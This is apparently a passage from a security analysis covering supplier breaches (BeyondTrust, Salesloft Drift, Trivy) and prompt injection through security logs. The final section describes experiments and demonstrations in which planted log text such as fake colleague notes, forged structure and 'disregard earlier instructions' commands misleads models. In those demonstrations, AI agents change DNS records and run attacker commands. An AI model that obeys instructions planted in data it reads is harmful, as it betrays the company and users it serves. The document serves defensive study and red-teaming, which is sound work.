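The attacker can exploit that limit as well. By trying 10 wrong passwords a second, the attacker can get 20 accounts disabled in 20 seconds. For the rest of the hour, the platform would not automatically disable an account that the attacker had actually stolen. The engineering firm attacked in 2023 had only about half an hour, so an hour without automatic response could be too long. The company could set separate limits for weak and strong evidence, so that failed logins cannot use up the allowance for confirmed break-ins. It would then have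 to decide in advance which evidence is strong, and a mistake would bring the problem back.

Splunk's *Prescriptive Adoption Motion*, a guide for new SOAR customers, recommends including human checks while a company introduces automation, although it treats full automation of incident response as the eventual goal. In its example, an analyst decides to suspend an account and the platform carries out the steps. This would defeat the lockout attack if the analyst noticed the pattern, but at night the decision might have to wait until someone woke up. A company without night staff could let the platform immediately end the user's sessions and require a new login, then leave the decision to disable the account until morning. This would keep out an intruder who had only a stolen session but let an employee targeted by the lockout attack log back in.

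## Access stolen through suppliers: BeyondTrust, Drift and Trivy

A company can guard every credential in its own SOAR platform and still be attacked through a supplier. In the Kaseya attack, criminals took over management servers that contractors ran. In three later attacks, intruders stole access from the suppliers themselves: BeyondTrust, which sells remote-support software; Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams; and Aqua Security, which maintains the security scanner Trivy. None of these attacks began with a customer's password, so stricter login rules at the customers would have done little to prevent them.

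### One key to BeyondTrust's hosted service

BeyondTrust's Remote Support lets a help desk view and control an employee's computer remotely. Customers either run it on their own appliance or use a version in BeyondTrust's cloud. According to WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, the incident involved 17 customers of the cloud version. The intruders obtained an API key for the service's infrastructure and used it to reset the passwords of local accounts, which exist only inside the product. Such accounts are usually not part of a company's single sign-on, so the login factors the company requires there may not apply to them.

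BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity at one customer on 2 December 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On 5 December it determined that the intruders had reached several customers, suspended their instances and revoked the key. It told the US Treasury, one of those customers, on 8 December.

In a letter to Congress dated 30 December, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) said that the key allowed the intruder to override the service's security, connect to workstations in the Departmental Offices and open unclassified documents. By the date of the letter, the service was offline and the Treasury had no evidence that the intruder still had access. The Treasury credited earlier spending on security with giving investigators detailed logs, but the letter does not mention any alarm from the Treasury's own systems before BeyondTrust's call.

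It also does not give the number of computers affected. Bleiberg and Tarabay (2025), in *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach*, cite a later Treasury report, reviewed by Bloomberg, that put the breach at more than 400 laptops and desktops and more than 3,000 files. The intruders also obtained employees' usernames and passwords, sensitive law-enforcement data and material on national-security reviews of foreign investments, but did not get into the department's email or classified systems. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that one of the computers belonged to Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary, and one of the two people said the intruders had opened fewer than 50 files on it.

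According to the same report, the intruders worked outside normal hours to avoid detection. The timing could have given them away, because a help desk rarely needs to control the computer of someone who has gone home. A company can compare its remote-support sessions with its help-desk tickets and investigate any session without a ticket. Night-time maintenance would cause some false alarms, but an intruder with only the vendor's key could not easily create a matching ticket.

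Help Net Security's *CISA says Treasury was the only US agency breached via BeyondTrust* reports that the attack reached no federal agency other than the Treasury, and that BeyondTrust had found no affected customers beyond the original group.

### Who was behind it, and how they got the key

The Treasury attributed the attack to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. Its investigators used the names Silk Typhoon and UNC5221, which security companies give to Chinese espionage groups. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions in January 2025 on Yin Kecheng, a hacker based in Shanghai. It linked him to China's Ministry of State Security and to the break-in but did not explain what he had done. The Justice Department later unsealed an indictment of Yin for malicious hacking, according to the Treasury.

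China's foreign ministry called the accusation "unwarranted and groundless". The American attribution names a person, but neither the letter nor the sanctions notice includes technical evidence that outsiders could check.

It is less clear how the intruders got the key. While investigating, BeyondTrust found and patched two flaws in its remote-access products. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the company's advisories did not describe either flaw as exploited. However, CISA added the critical one, CVE-2024-12356, to its list of exploited flaws, and Unit 42 later wrote that Silk Typhoon had exploited it in the Treasury breach. The intruders may have used this flaw to get the key, but Unit 42 does not describe that step.

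### Attacks on BeyondTrust appliances in 2026

Attackers exploited Remote Support twice more in 2026, both times through flaws in the software. The attacks mainly endangered customers who ran their own appliances.

On 6 February, BeyondTrust (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-1731, which let an attacker run commands on the appliance without logging in. BeyondTrust had patched all its cloud customers by 2 February, but customers with their own appliances had to install the fix themselves unless they had subscribed to automatic updates. Unit 42 counted more than 16,400 vulnerable instances exposed to the internet.

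Those customers had very little time. SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks* reports that attackers began exploiting the flaw within 24 hours after a working demonstration was published on 10 February. CISA listed the flaw on 13 February, gave federal agencies three days to deal with it, and later added that ransomware groups had used it.

Unit 42 saw attackers create domain accounts and install other remote-management tools, as the intruders who exploited N-central did that August. In some cases, the attackers Unit 42 observed took over the appliance's main administrator account for 60 seconds, then restored the old password. Because the password still works, the administrator has no obvious reason to suspect anything, so responders need to check for accounts created and tools installed around the time of the attack.

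Attackers were exploiting the second flaw, CVE-2026-102764, before BeyondTrust knew about it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026) attributes the attacks to Armory Castle, its new name for UNC5221. If the Treasury's investigators were right about that group, it had returned to the same vendor's product less than two years later. *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust traced the first exploitation to 29 August. BeyondTrust got its first hint on 27 September, from news of an attack on another vendor's appliances, and disclosed the flaw on 15 October. The intruders therefore had up to 47 days before any customer could install a patch.

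Greig reports that they obtained every credential stored on the appliance and changed files that survive a restart or a configuration reset. Installing the patch would not undo those changes or invalidate the stolen credentials. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, advised customers to treat any vulnerable appliance reachable from the internet as potentially compromised until someone had examined it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026) describes how the group later used another previously unknown flaw to get into a VMware server, which runs virtual computers.

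BeyondTrust's cloud customers got the February patch first, but cloud hosting had not kept intruders out, as was also the case with ScreenConnect. In 2024, intruders used one stolen key to BeyondTrust's cloud service to get into 17 customers' instances.

### Delegated tokens and the second login factor

Salesloft's Drift puts an AI chat agent on a company's website to talk to visitors. According to TechRadar's *Salesloft breached to steal OAuth tokens for Salesforce data-theft attacks*, Drift copies conversations, sales leads and support cases into Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

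To let Drift do this, an administrator at the customer logs in to Salesforce, passes the second login factor if the company requires one, and approves the access Drift requests. Salesforce then gives Drift delegated tokens, which let a program act within the rights a person has approved. One advantage of this standard procedure, called OAuth, is that Drift never learns the administrator's password.

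OAuth commonly gives a program two tokens. The program sends the access token with each request, and this token usually expires within hours. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the program uses it to get new access tokens, so an administrator doesn't have to log in several times a day to keep the chat agent connected.

The thieves took both access tokens and refresh tokens. The administrator had supplied the second factor when connecting Drift, perhaps years earlier, and Salesforce did not require it again when it received a valid token. If access tokens lasted two hours (an assumed figure), they would have expired 144 times between 8 August 2025, when the known thefts began, and 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, but a thief with the refresh token could have obtained a new one each time. Changing the administrator's password might not have helped, as with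 stolen ScreenConnect sessions.

### What the Drift thieves took

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how intruders, whom Google tracks as UNC6395, exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts until at least 18 August. The intruders counted the records of each type, then retrieved details of users and support cases. Google concluded that they mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers often paste such secrets into support cases, so one stolen token could give the intruders access to systems that Drift had never connected to.

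Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though its own advisory gives no total. Those that confirmed a theft include the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them.

The theft was wider than first reported. On 26 August Google passed on Salesloft's statement that the campaign affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised, so companies that had checked only Salesforce had more to investigate.

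Google's correction also shows the value of limited access. The email tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the intruders could not use them to read a company's other mailboxes. An organisation-wide mail permission, like the one the invented company gave its SOAR platform, would have exposed every mailbox.

Salesloft later said that the intruders had been in its GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens there. TechRadar reported that ShinyHunters, an extortion group, claimed responsibility, but such groups have reason to claim well-known attacks.

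In this case, intruders stole access that companies had granted to an AI product. The product had no response authority. The intruders did not have to deceive its model, or even use it, because Salesforce accepted the tokens from any program that presented them. If an AI response agent had tokens that allowed it to isolate computers, someone who copied them could do the same, even if the agent's model had been trained to resist planted instructions. Giving each agent a separate identity would make the misuse easier to trace.

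### Trivy, a scanner altered to collect secrets

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known flaws and exposed passwords. Many development teams run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their product. The build system typically holds the credentials for publishing the software and for changing the company's cloud servers. Trivy has no response authority, but in many setups it runs where it can read those credentials.

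According to Aqua Security, attackers exploited a misconfigured automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub project in late February 2026 and stole a privileged token. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The attackers may have used an old credential that still worked to obtain the new ones.

On 19 March the attackers published an altered version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also changed the packaged steps that teams use to run Trivy on GitHub. Users select a version of a step by its tag, and the attackers pointed almost all of the existing tags to malicious code. A team that had used the same tag for a year could therefore run the attackers' code in its next build without changing anything.

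The malicious code collected cloud keys, access tokens and other secrets from the build system, sent them to the attackers and then let the real scan run, so the team saw its usual results. The theft would also have been hard to detect through monitoring, because a scanner that looks for exposed passwords is supposed to read many files.

According to Aqua's timeline, the altered program was available for about three hours and the altered GitHub step for about twelve. Three days later, the attackers published more malicious copies of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-made software packages. The first clean-up had therefore not removed all their access.

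### From Trivy to other victims

Investigators linked some of the stolen secrets to further attacks. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software library that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers had got the project's publishing credential through Trivy, which ran in its build system. The malicious versions stole credentials from computers that installed them. The site that distributes the library blocked both versions within hours.

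CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, concluded with high confidence that the attackers had also used the Trivy compromise to obtain a key to one of the European Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. They used the key to create another, attached to an existing user, and took data belonging to the Commission and other EU bodies that used its web-hosting service. ShinyHunters then published the data.

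Researchers blamed a group called TeamPCP for the Trivy attack and for similar malicious code that appeared on 23 March in GitHub steps from Checkmarx, another security company. Shared code and servers are good evidence of a common attacker, but weaker evidence that a secret stolen through Trivy was used to break into Checkmarx, since one group can have several ways in. The accounts from LiteLLM and CERT-EU are stronger on this point because each identifies the credential involved.

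### Who could cut off the intruders

| | BeyondTrust | Drift | Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier held | A key to its cloud remote-support service | Delegated tokens for customers' Salesforce data and some Google mailboxes | The credentials for publishing Trivy, which ran beside customers' own secrets |
| How long the intruders could use it | From 2 December 2024 at the latest until 5 December | From 8 August 2025 at the latest until 20 August for Salesforce | About 3 to 12 hours for the main altered versions; longer for secrets that customers did not replace |
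| Who could revoke it | BeyondTrust | Salesloft, the connected service or the customer | Aqua for its publishing credentials; each customer for its own secrets |
| How customers found out | BeyondTrust told them | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google told them | Public warnings, or alerts from their own systems |

The Treasury could not have revoked BeyondTrust's key, and probably did not know it existed. It could only have disconnected the whole service. Before signing a contract, a customer can ask whether one credential opens several customers' systems, what that credential can change, and how quickly the supplier promises to report its loss. A supplier that cannot say who holds its master keys is a poor choice for remote access to a government department, although the answers to these questions are hard to verify.

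Drift's customers could have revoked their own tokens at any time if they had known of the theft. Google saw the Salesforce thefts continue until at least 18 August, and the tokens were revoked two days later, so the revocation may have stopped very little. It also didn't protect the passwords and cloud keys in the exported records, which each customer had to find and replace. The intruders had deleted the jobs that ran their queries, but Larsen and colleagues found that the logs were intact, so customers could still work out what had been taken.

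Anyone can use Trivy without registering, so Aqua had no complete list of users to warn. A company first had to know that Trivy ran in its build systems, sometimes inside a step another team had written. It then had to check whether a build had run during the few hours when the altered versions were available. If one had, the safe course was to replace every secret that build could access, even if no one had yet misused it.

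Aqua's first clean-up also shows why responders should revoke an intruder's access before issuing new credentials, even if this stops builds for a few hours. If the intruder still holds a token that can read stored secrets, they can use it to read the replacements. Suppliers tend to avoid interrupting builds, but Aqua's gradual approach harmed its customers.

### What short-lived, narrow tokens would have changed

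A short credential lifetime helps most when the thief has only a copy of the credential. If BeyondTrust's key had expired after an hour, the intruders would have had to steal a new one every hour. The expiry would have locked them out if they could no longer get into BeyondTrust's systems, but would have made little difference if they could still get to where the service stored its keys.

Narrower rights would have been more useful at BeyondTrust. If each customer had had a separate key, and the keys had not all been stored together, stealing one would have exposed one customer instead of 17. A key that could not reset passwords would have blocked the known method of attack. BeyondTrust staff would still occasionally have needed to help a locked-out customer, but that could have required temporary access and the customer's agreement.

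Drift's access tokens were probably short-lived already, but that didn't help because refresh tokens can be used to get new ones. Services can issue refresh tokens that work only once and are replaced after each use. If a thief and the real program both use the same refresh token, the service detects the reuse and can cancel the connection. That might have exposed the Drift thieves early, although it would also have disconnected some customers' chat agents.

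Restricting where a token can be used from could have helped more. Larsen and colleagues list 20 internet addresses that the intruders used, 18 of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Drift had no evident reason to contact Salesforce through Tor. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's known servers, it would have rejected those requests. Intruders who could run programs inside Drift's cloud environment might have got around this restriction, but they would have had to keep working where Salesloft could find them.

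Customers could also have given Drift less access. A chat agent that creates sales leads has little need to read years of support cases, and one that handles support may need only the cases it opened. But the supplier usually decides which permissions its product requests, and the customer may have to accept them all or do without the product. Customers could have removed passwords from old support cases without Salesloft's cooperation, which would have reduced the damage.

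In the Trivy attack, short-lived credentials would have left the thieves less time to act. Instead of storing a permanent key, a build system can request a cloud credential for a single job that expires when the job ends or soon afterwards. But attackers who collect secrets automatically can also use them automatically, and they need only a few seconds to create a lasting key like the one the thieves created in the Commission's account. The temporary credential therefore also has to lack permission to create other credentials.

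The simplest protection would have been to deny the scanner access to the secrets. A team can run the scan in one job, with only the credentials needed to read the code, and publish the software from another job that does not run Trivy. If LiteLLM's build system had worked this way, an altered scanner would not have found the publishing credential. The separation takes some effort to set up, and a careless change can undo it, but it protects against any malicious scanner, even if the scanner's owner has not yet noticed the problem.

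### When to pin a version, and when to update

Pinning means telling a build system to use one exact version of a program. A real pin uses a fingerprint calculated from the code itself, so attackers cannot substitute different code without causing a mismatch. Many teams thought they had pinned Trivy's GitHub step because they had specified a version tag, but the attackers, like the project's maintainers, could move that tag to different code.

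A team that had pinned the step to a fingerprint from before the attack would have kept running the old code. It would also have needed to pin the version of the Trivy program, because a safe step could still have downloaded the altered program if it was set to use the newest version. The team could still have checked for new flaws with a pinned scanner, since Trivy downloads its list of known flaws separately.

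Teams eventually have to update a pinned program, and the new version may be malicious. Waiting a few days before accepting a release would have avoided the malicious versions published on 19 March, because Aqua withdrew them within hours. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem during the delay. If everyone waited three days, attackers would have an incentive to write code that stayed inactive for longer.

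Pinning would not have protected the Treasury or Drift's customers, because their suppliers ran the software and chose its version. It would have harmed a company running its own BeyondTrust appliance in February 2026, when attackers began exploiting the flaw within a day of the public demonstration. A sensible policy therefore depends on the product. A scanner in a build system can usually wait a few days for an ordinary update, but a remote-access appliance on the open internet needs an urgent fix the same day. Taking the appliance's login page off the open internet would give its owner more time to install the fix, and Unit 42 recommends limiting such interfaces to an internal management network.

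## Instructions planted in logs that AI agents read

An attacker may only need to send a company a web request to influence an AI system that reads the company's security logs. The company's tools record the request, and the AI system later reads the record. By contrast, the intruders who attacked BeyondTrust, Drift and Trivy had to steal a credential before they could do any harm.

### Who writes a security log

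A web server normally logs the address each visitor requested and the name of the visitor's browser. The visitor's software supplies both, and it can send any text as the browser name. The log entry for a failed login includes whatever someone typed as the username. When malware looks up a server, the lookup log includes a name that the malware's author chose. Jeff Brown, an adviser who spoke to IANS for *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), extends the list to intrusion alerts, error trackers, mailboxes for reported phishing, fraud alerts, support tickets and vendors' bulletins.

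Security teams keep the text in logs exactly as it arrived because it is evidence. If someone submits a database command through a web form, the analyst needs to see the command. A fixed rule can search the text for a known pattern, and nothing written in the log will change what it searches for. But a language model receives the company's instructions and the log entries together as text. This makes prompt injection possible, because the model may follow a sentence in a log entry as if the company had written it.

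Much of the earlier research on planted instructions dealt with web pages and documents, where the attacker has to hope that a model opens the right one. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that logs remove this difficulty. The targeted company records whatever traffic the attacker sends, so one request can carry both an attack and a note excusing it. If the attack sets off an alert, the model is even more likely to see the note, because its job is to read alerts.

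An outsider who plants text in a log usually learns nothing about how the model responded. This puts them at a disadvantage compared with someone chatting with the model, who sees its answers.

### An experiment with a model that could only write

Pandey and Bhujang tested how effective planted text is against GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assumed the attacker had no password or access to the internal network, and knew that a language model read the logs but had not seen its instructions. The model had no tools. The researchers tested it separately on labelling log entries, summarising them and recommending a response.

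They tried four kinds of planted text:

- a plain command to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, in which a supposed member of the security team vouched for the entry
- forged structure, which imitated the end of the log and the start of a verdict
- a command disguised as encoded data

The study also compared four ways of configuring the model. The first had no defence. The second put each log field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model saw them. The fourth kept the tags without the filter and restricted the model's answer to one of a few predefined forms.

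The researchers tested 48 conditions, combining three tasks, four kinds of text and four set-ups. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing and database-command injection. The researchers added planted text to one field of each malicious entry and did not change the 80 harmless ones. They counted an attempt as successful if the model labelled an attack benign, recommended no action or discouraged escalation. For summaries, an attempt succeeded if the summary omitted the attack, followed the planted instruction or wrongly concluded that the activity was harmless.

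The table gives the success rates for false authority and forged structure, the two kinds of text that accounted for nearly all the successful attacks. The bottom row gives the average across all four kinds.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Tagged fields | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
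| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all 12 conditions | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Plain commands never changed a label from malicious to benign under any defence, and they succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Disguised commands always failed. These failures serve as a rough control, because the model labelled none of the attacks benign when the added text was ineffective. The planted text, rather than ordinary error, therefore probably caused the model's mistakes in the other conditions.

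False authority, a note in the browser-name field that claimed to come from a colleague, led the undefended model to label 82 of the 120 attacks benign. Pandey and Bhujang think the model recognised the attacks but gave too much weight to the note, though they did not test that explanation separately. A new analyst might also defer to a senior colleague's note, but would find it odd to see one in that field.

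The summaries were worse, and their failures were harder to spot. With forged structure and no defence, 96% of the model's summaries were misleading, though none explicitly labelled the activity "benign". The model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. In one example, it described an obvious database attack as routine application traffic. A company that checked the summaries only for false verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures, and busy analysts read summaries to avoid reading the logs themselves.

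### Why the defences helped unevenly

Telling the model to distrust the log fields cut the success rate of false-authority attacks from 68% to 15% when the model was labelling entries, but only from 49% to 44% when it was writing summaries. A summary leaves the model many more choices about what to mention and how to phrase it, so planted text can affect the result in more ways.

Fixed answers had the lowest average attack success rate but were not the best defence for every task. When attacks used false authority in the labelling task, 33% succeeded against fixed answers, compared with 15% against the tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the choice of answers tipped more decisions towards benign. This is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with their method, which gave the model "suspicious" as a middle option. With 120 attacks per condition, the margin of error is about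 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% could be due to chance, while the difference between 15% and 33% is less likely to be.

The researchers did not test the filter and the fixed answers together. The combination might work better than either alone, since the filter works on the text before the model reads it and the fixed answers limit what the model can write afterwards, but it might also raise more false alarms. The researchers included harmless entries to catch a defence that called everything malicious, but their tables report results only for the malicious entries.

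The averages understate the risk of every set-up in practice, because half of the conditions used plain or disguised commands, which an attacker who had read the paper would avoid. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average success rate is about 51% without a defence and 24% with fixed answers.

These rates may not hold for other systems. The researchers tested one model at one point in time, on entries they had generated from templates. Production systems often truncate or reformat long fields, which might destroy planted text or make it more effective. The attacker in the experiment also never revised a failed attempt.

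Such results go out of date quickly, as the researchers found with their own simple simulator. They built it from earlier studies of prompt injection, and it predicted that plain commands would make an undefended model clear 92% of the attacks, but the actual figure was zero. A company could make the same mistake by applying the GPT-4o mini results to whatever model it uses now.

### Ten attempts instead of one

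A defence that stops almost nine in ten attempts is much less reassuring when an attacker can send many requests. If each attempt has an 11.8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.882^10, or about 71.5%.

In practice, attempts are not independent. Pandey and Bhujang set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. At that setting, a model that resists an instruction planted in a log entry once will nearly always resist it in an identical entry, so sending the entry ten times gains the attacker little.

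The 11.8% is also an average over twelve conditions that differ greatly. In five of them the attack never worked, and ten attempts would presumably have failed too. If an attacker picked one condition at random and used it for all ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 45%, not 71.5%, even if the attempts were independent. For an attacker who used false authority against a model labelling entries with fixed answers, that chance would be about 98%.

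Attackers can also learn from an AI agent's refusals. Researchers at Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, had one AI session devise an attack on another. Tenet told SecurityWeek for *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* that each refusal by the target revealed wording it would accept. An outsider would not see refusals from a company's own system, but could practise on the same commercial model and then send the company only the version that worked.

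Whether one success is enough depends on what the attacker wants. If an intruder leaves ten log entries and needs the model to label all of them benign, the chance of success is only about 2%, even with a 68% success rate per entry, if the model judges each independently. One correct label may be enough to start an investigation. But if the model can act, and the attacker only needs it to run a command or change a setting, one success is enough, and the failed attempts may matter only if someone notices them. A company should therefore treat planted instructions in its logs as a sign of attack even when its model ignored them.

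### How a blocked request changed a company's DNS

On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON hackers' conference in Las Vegas, Tenet demonstrated an attack it called GhostJacking on AI agents that could take actions. According to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attack worked on agents connected to the widely used services Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry.

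Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and filters out attacks with a firewall. In Tenet's test, the researchers sent a request that the firewall would block, with planted text in place of the browser's name. The firewall blocked it and logged its contents word for word. The planted text looked like a security scanner's output and described a fault in the company's DNS, the records that direct its web and email traffic.

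When a user asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treated the fault as real. It changed the DNS records to point to the attacker's domain and reported that the problem was resolved. Someone who controls a company's DNS can show its customers a copy of its website and receive its email, including the password-reset messages that other services send to staff.

The firewall worked as intended and blocked all of the attacker's requests to the website, but the log entry reached an agent with more privileges than the website had. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent was a confused deputy. It had permission to read the firewall's log and to change the company's Cloudflare settings. Without permission to change the settings, it could have given the user bad advice but could not have changed the DNS itself.

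Tenet's demonstration used an agent in Cursor, a programming tool. Tenet also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, and reported that the attack worked nine times out of ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* adds that this test used the set-up Cloudflare recommends.

That is far above the 11.8% average for GPT-4o mini with fixed answers, but the two figures are not comparable. Pandey and Bhujang added general-purpose phrases to randomly chosen fields, whereas Tenet wrote text for one task on one platform. Tenet's agent also had a reason to act, because its user had asked it to look into security events and the planted text gave it a problem to solve.

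### Planted error reports

Datadog and Sentry collect error reports from other companies' software. A website that uses either service includes a key in its public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the key and send false reports. The key allows nothing else, so exposing it seems harmless if only people read the reports, directly or in charts.

In the Datadog test, the researchers planted a false urgent alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent read the alert and ran the attacker's command, which exposed cloud credentials. A real attacker could have used those credentials to return later without deceiving the agent again. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these Datadog keys in public.

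The Sentry test involved two agents. Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, read a false report and presented the attacker's suggested repair as its own finding. A coding agent then relied on that finding and ran the attacker's program. Antipov (2026), in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл*, a Russian-language report on the research, points out that the second agent never received the planted instruction directly. A company that lets one agent read logs and another make changes could therefore still be vulnerable if the second acts on whatever the first writes.

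Tenet had published a simpler version of the Sentry attack in June. In that version, Tenet told the agents beforehand to treat the output of their tools as untrusted, but they still ran the code. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent comes to see the planted repair as a result of its own investigation, so it does not apply the warning about outside material. An agent's behaviour does not show this directly, but the explanation would also fit the GPT-4o mini results, in which a similar warning was much more effective for simple labels than for summaries.

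### How far to trust Tenet's figures

Tenet sells protection against the kind of attack it demonstrated. Former Cisco researchers launched the company publicly in June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*), eight days after it published the first Sentry attack. The August results were demonstrations by the company's own staff rather than attacks by criminals. They are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed elsewhere.

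News reports of the nine-in-ten result omit the number of attempts. If Tenet made ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Even 55% would be far too high for an agent that can redirect a company's email.

The estimates of how many companies are exposed vary much more. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations, including six in the Fortune 500, with a Cloudflare set-up that might be vulnerable. Tenet also gives a figure of more than 15,000, an estimate of how common the set-up might be, which Antipov explains it extrapolated from 73 public items connected with 48 companies. Antipov also says that 2,700 organisations show signs of the vulnerable set-up, but that figure is probably the number of Datadog keys, given by mistake.

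Infosecurity Magazine says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This claim seems to be based on market share, since 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if it also lets an agent read the firewall's log and change the firewall's settings. The best-supported figure is 48 organisations, though Tenet did not show that an attack would work at each of them.

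Tenet Security's June research extended beyond its own machines. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors in what it calls controlled testing, with confirmed cases ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry keys. This is the strongest evidence that agents in ordinary use will run planted commands, though it concerns tools used by programmers, not security teams.

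Tenet's claim that defenders would see nothing, because the agent takes only actions it has permission to take, is too strong for the Cloudflare attack. DNS records are public, and a company that checks its own from outside would notice one that had been changed to point to an unfamiliar server. Finding out who made the change would be harder. If the agent uses an employee's login, the logs may name the employee, and Brown warned IANS that a regulated company might then be unable to establish who was responsible.

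### What the platforms did

Tenet reported the attacks to all three platforms in June. According to TechSpective, Sentry called the underlying problem "technically indefensible", meaning that the company could not fix it with a patch. A platform could try to filter out suspicious wording, but planted text still succeeded 13.2% of the time on average against the filter in the GPT-4o mini experiment. Attackers can also change their wording after reading about the last attack.

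The news reports give Cloudflare's and Datadog's positions only through Tenet, which told SC Media that the platforms accept they cannot close the gap themselves. There is a good argument for that view, since a firewall log without the attacker's text would be much less useful to investigators, and an error tracker that refused reports from strangers' browsers would miss most errors. Cloudflare also cannot know what else a customer's agent can do. But it chooses which set-up to recommend, and if Tenet's account is right, the recommended one let the same agent read attackers' text and change DNS.

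Cloudflare (2026) describes a more cautious design for its managed security service, in which a team of AI agents analyses alerts and passes recommendations to human analysts, while ordinary software separately collects the evidence in fixed steps. The company published this in October, two months after Tenet's talk, but did not present it as a reply. Planted text could still distort an agent's recommendation, and the analyst would have to notice the error.

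Tenet had also found a related flaw that allowed data to be sent out of Claude Desktop's sandbox, which restricts the servers that the program can contact. Anthropic fixed it before the talk. It was a conventional software fault with a definite repair, so it was easier to deal with than an agent that acts on instructions planted in what it reads.

### Newer models and real attackers

Neither experiment used the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Newer models may resist the same text much better, just as GPT-4o mini resisted the plain commands that had worked on earlier models. But they may also follow more complicated planted instructions, and companies tend to give more capable models more access rights. A company cannot tell from an old success rate which effect is larger in its own system.

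A company can find out more by testing its own agent with its own logs and permissions. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method based on a study of 14 models. The method is adaptive, so the tester revises the attack in response to the results, and it isolates one variable at a time. Both features would help answer questions that the earlier experiments leave open. Changing the model while keeping the text and tools the same can show whether an upgrade made the agent safer. If the tester never revises the text, however, the results may only show that the agent resists older attacks.

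Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. This does not establish that anyone has used such a tool to take over a security team's agent, but trying takes little effort, because an attacker who already sends thousands of automated requests a day can add a sentence to each of them.

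### A misled judgement and a misused right

GPT-4o mini gave wrong answers in the first experiment, but it could not change anything. An attacker's gain from a wrong answer depends on who relies on it. An analyst who accepts a false summary may close the case and leave the intruder free to continue for another week. But the original log entry still exists, the EDR product may raise its own alert, and a colleague can later reread the evidence and reach the right conclusion.

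The agent in the Cloudflare test made the same kind of mistake and then used its permissions to act on it. By the time anyone rereads the log and corrects the agent's judgement, the company's email may already have gone to the attacker. The damage depends more on what the agent had permission to do than on how badly the text misled it.

Better resistance to planted text therefore helps more when people check the model's output. Fixed answers cut GPT-4o mini's average rate of misleading summaries from 38% to 16%, which makes the model a noticeably better assistant for analysts who check its summaries. The same improvement would not make it safe to let the model change DNS records without approval, especially if attackers can keep trying.

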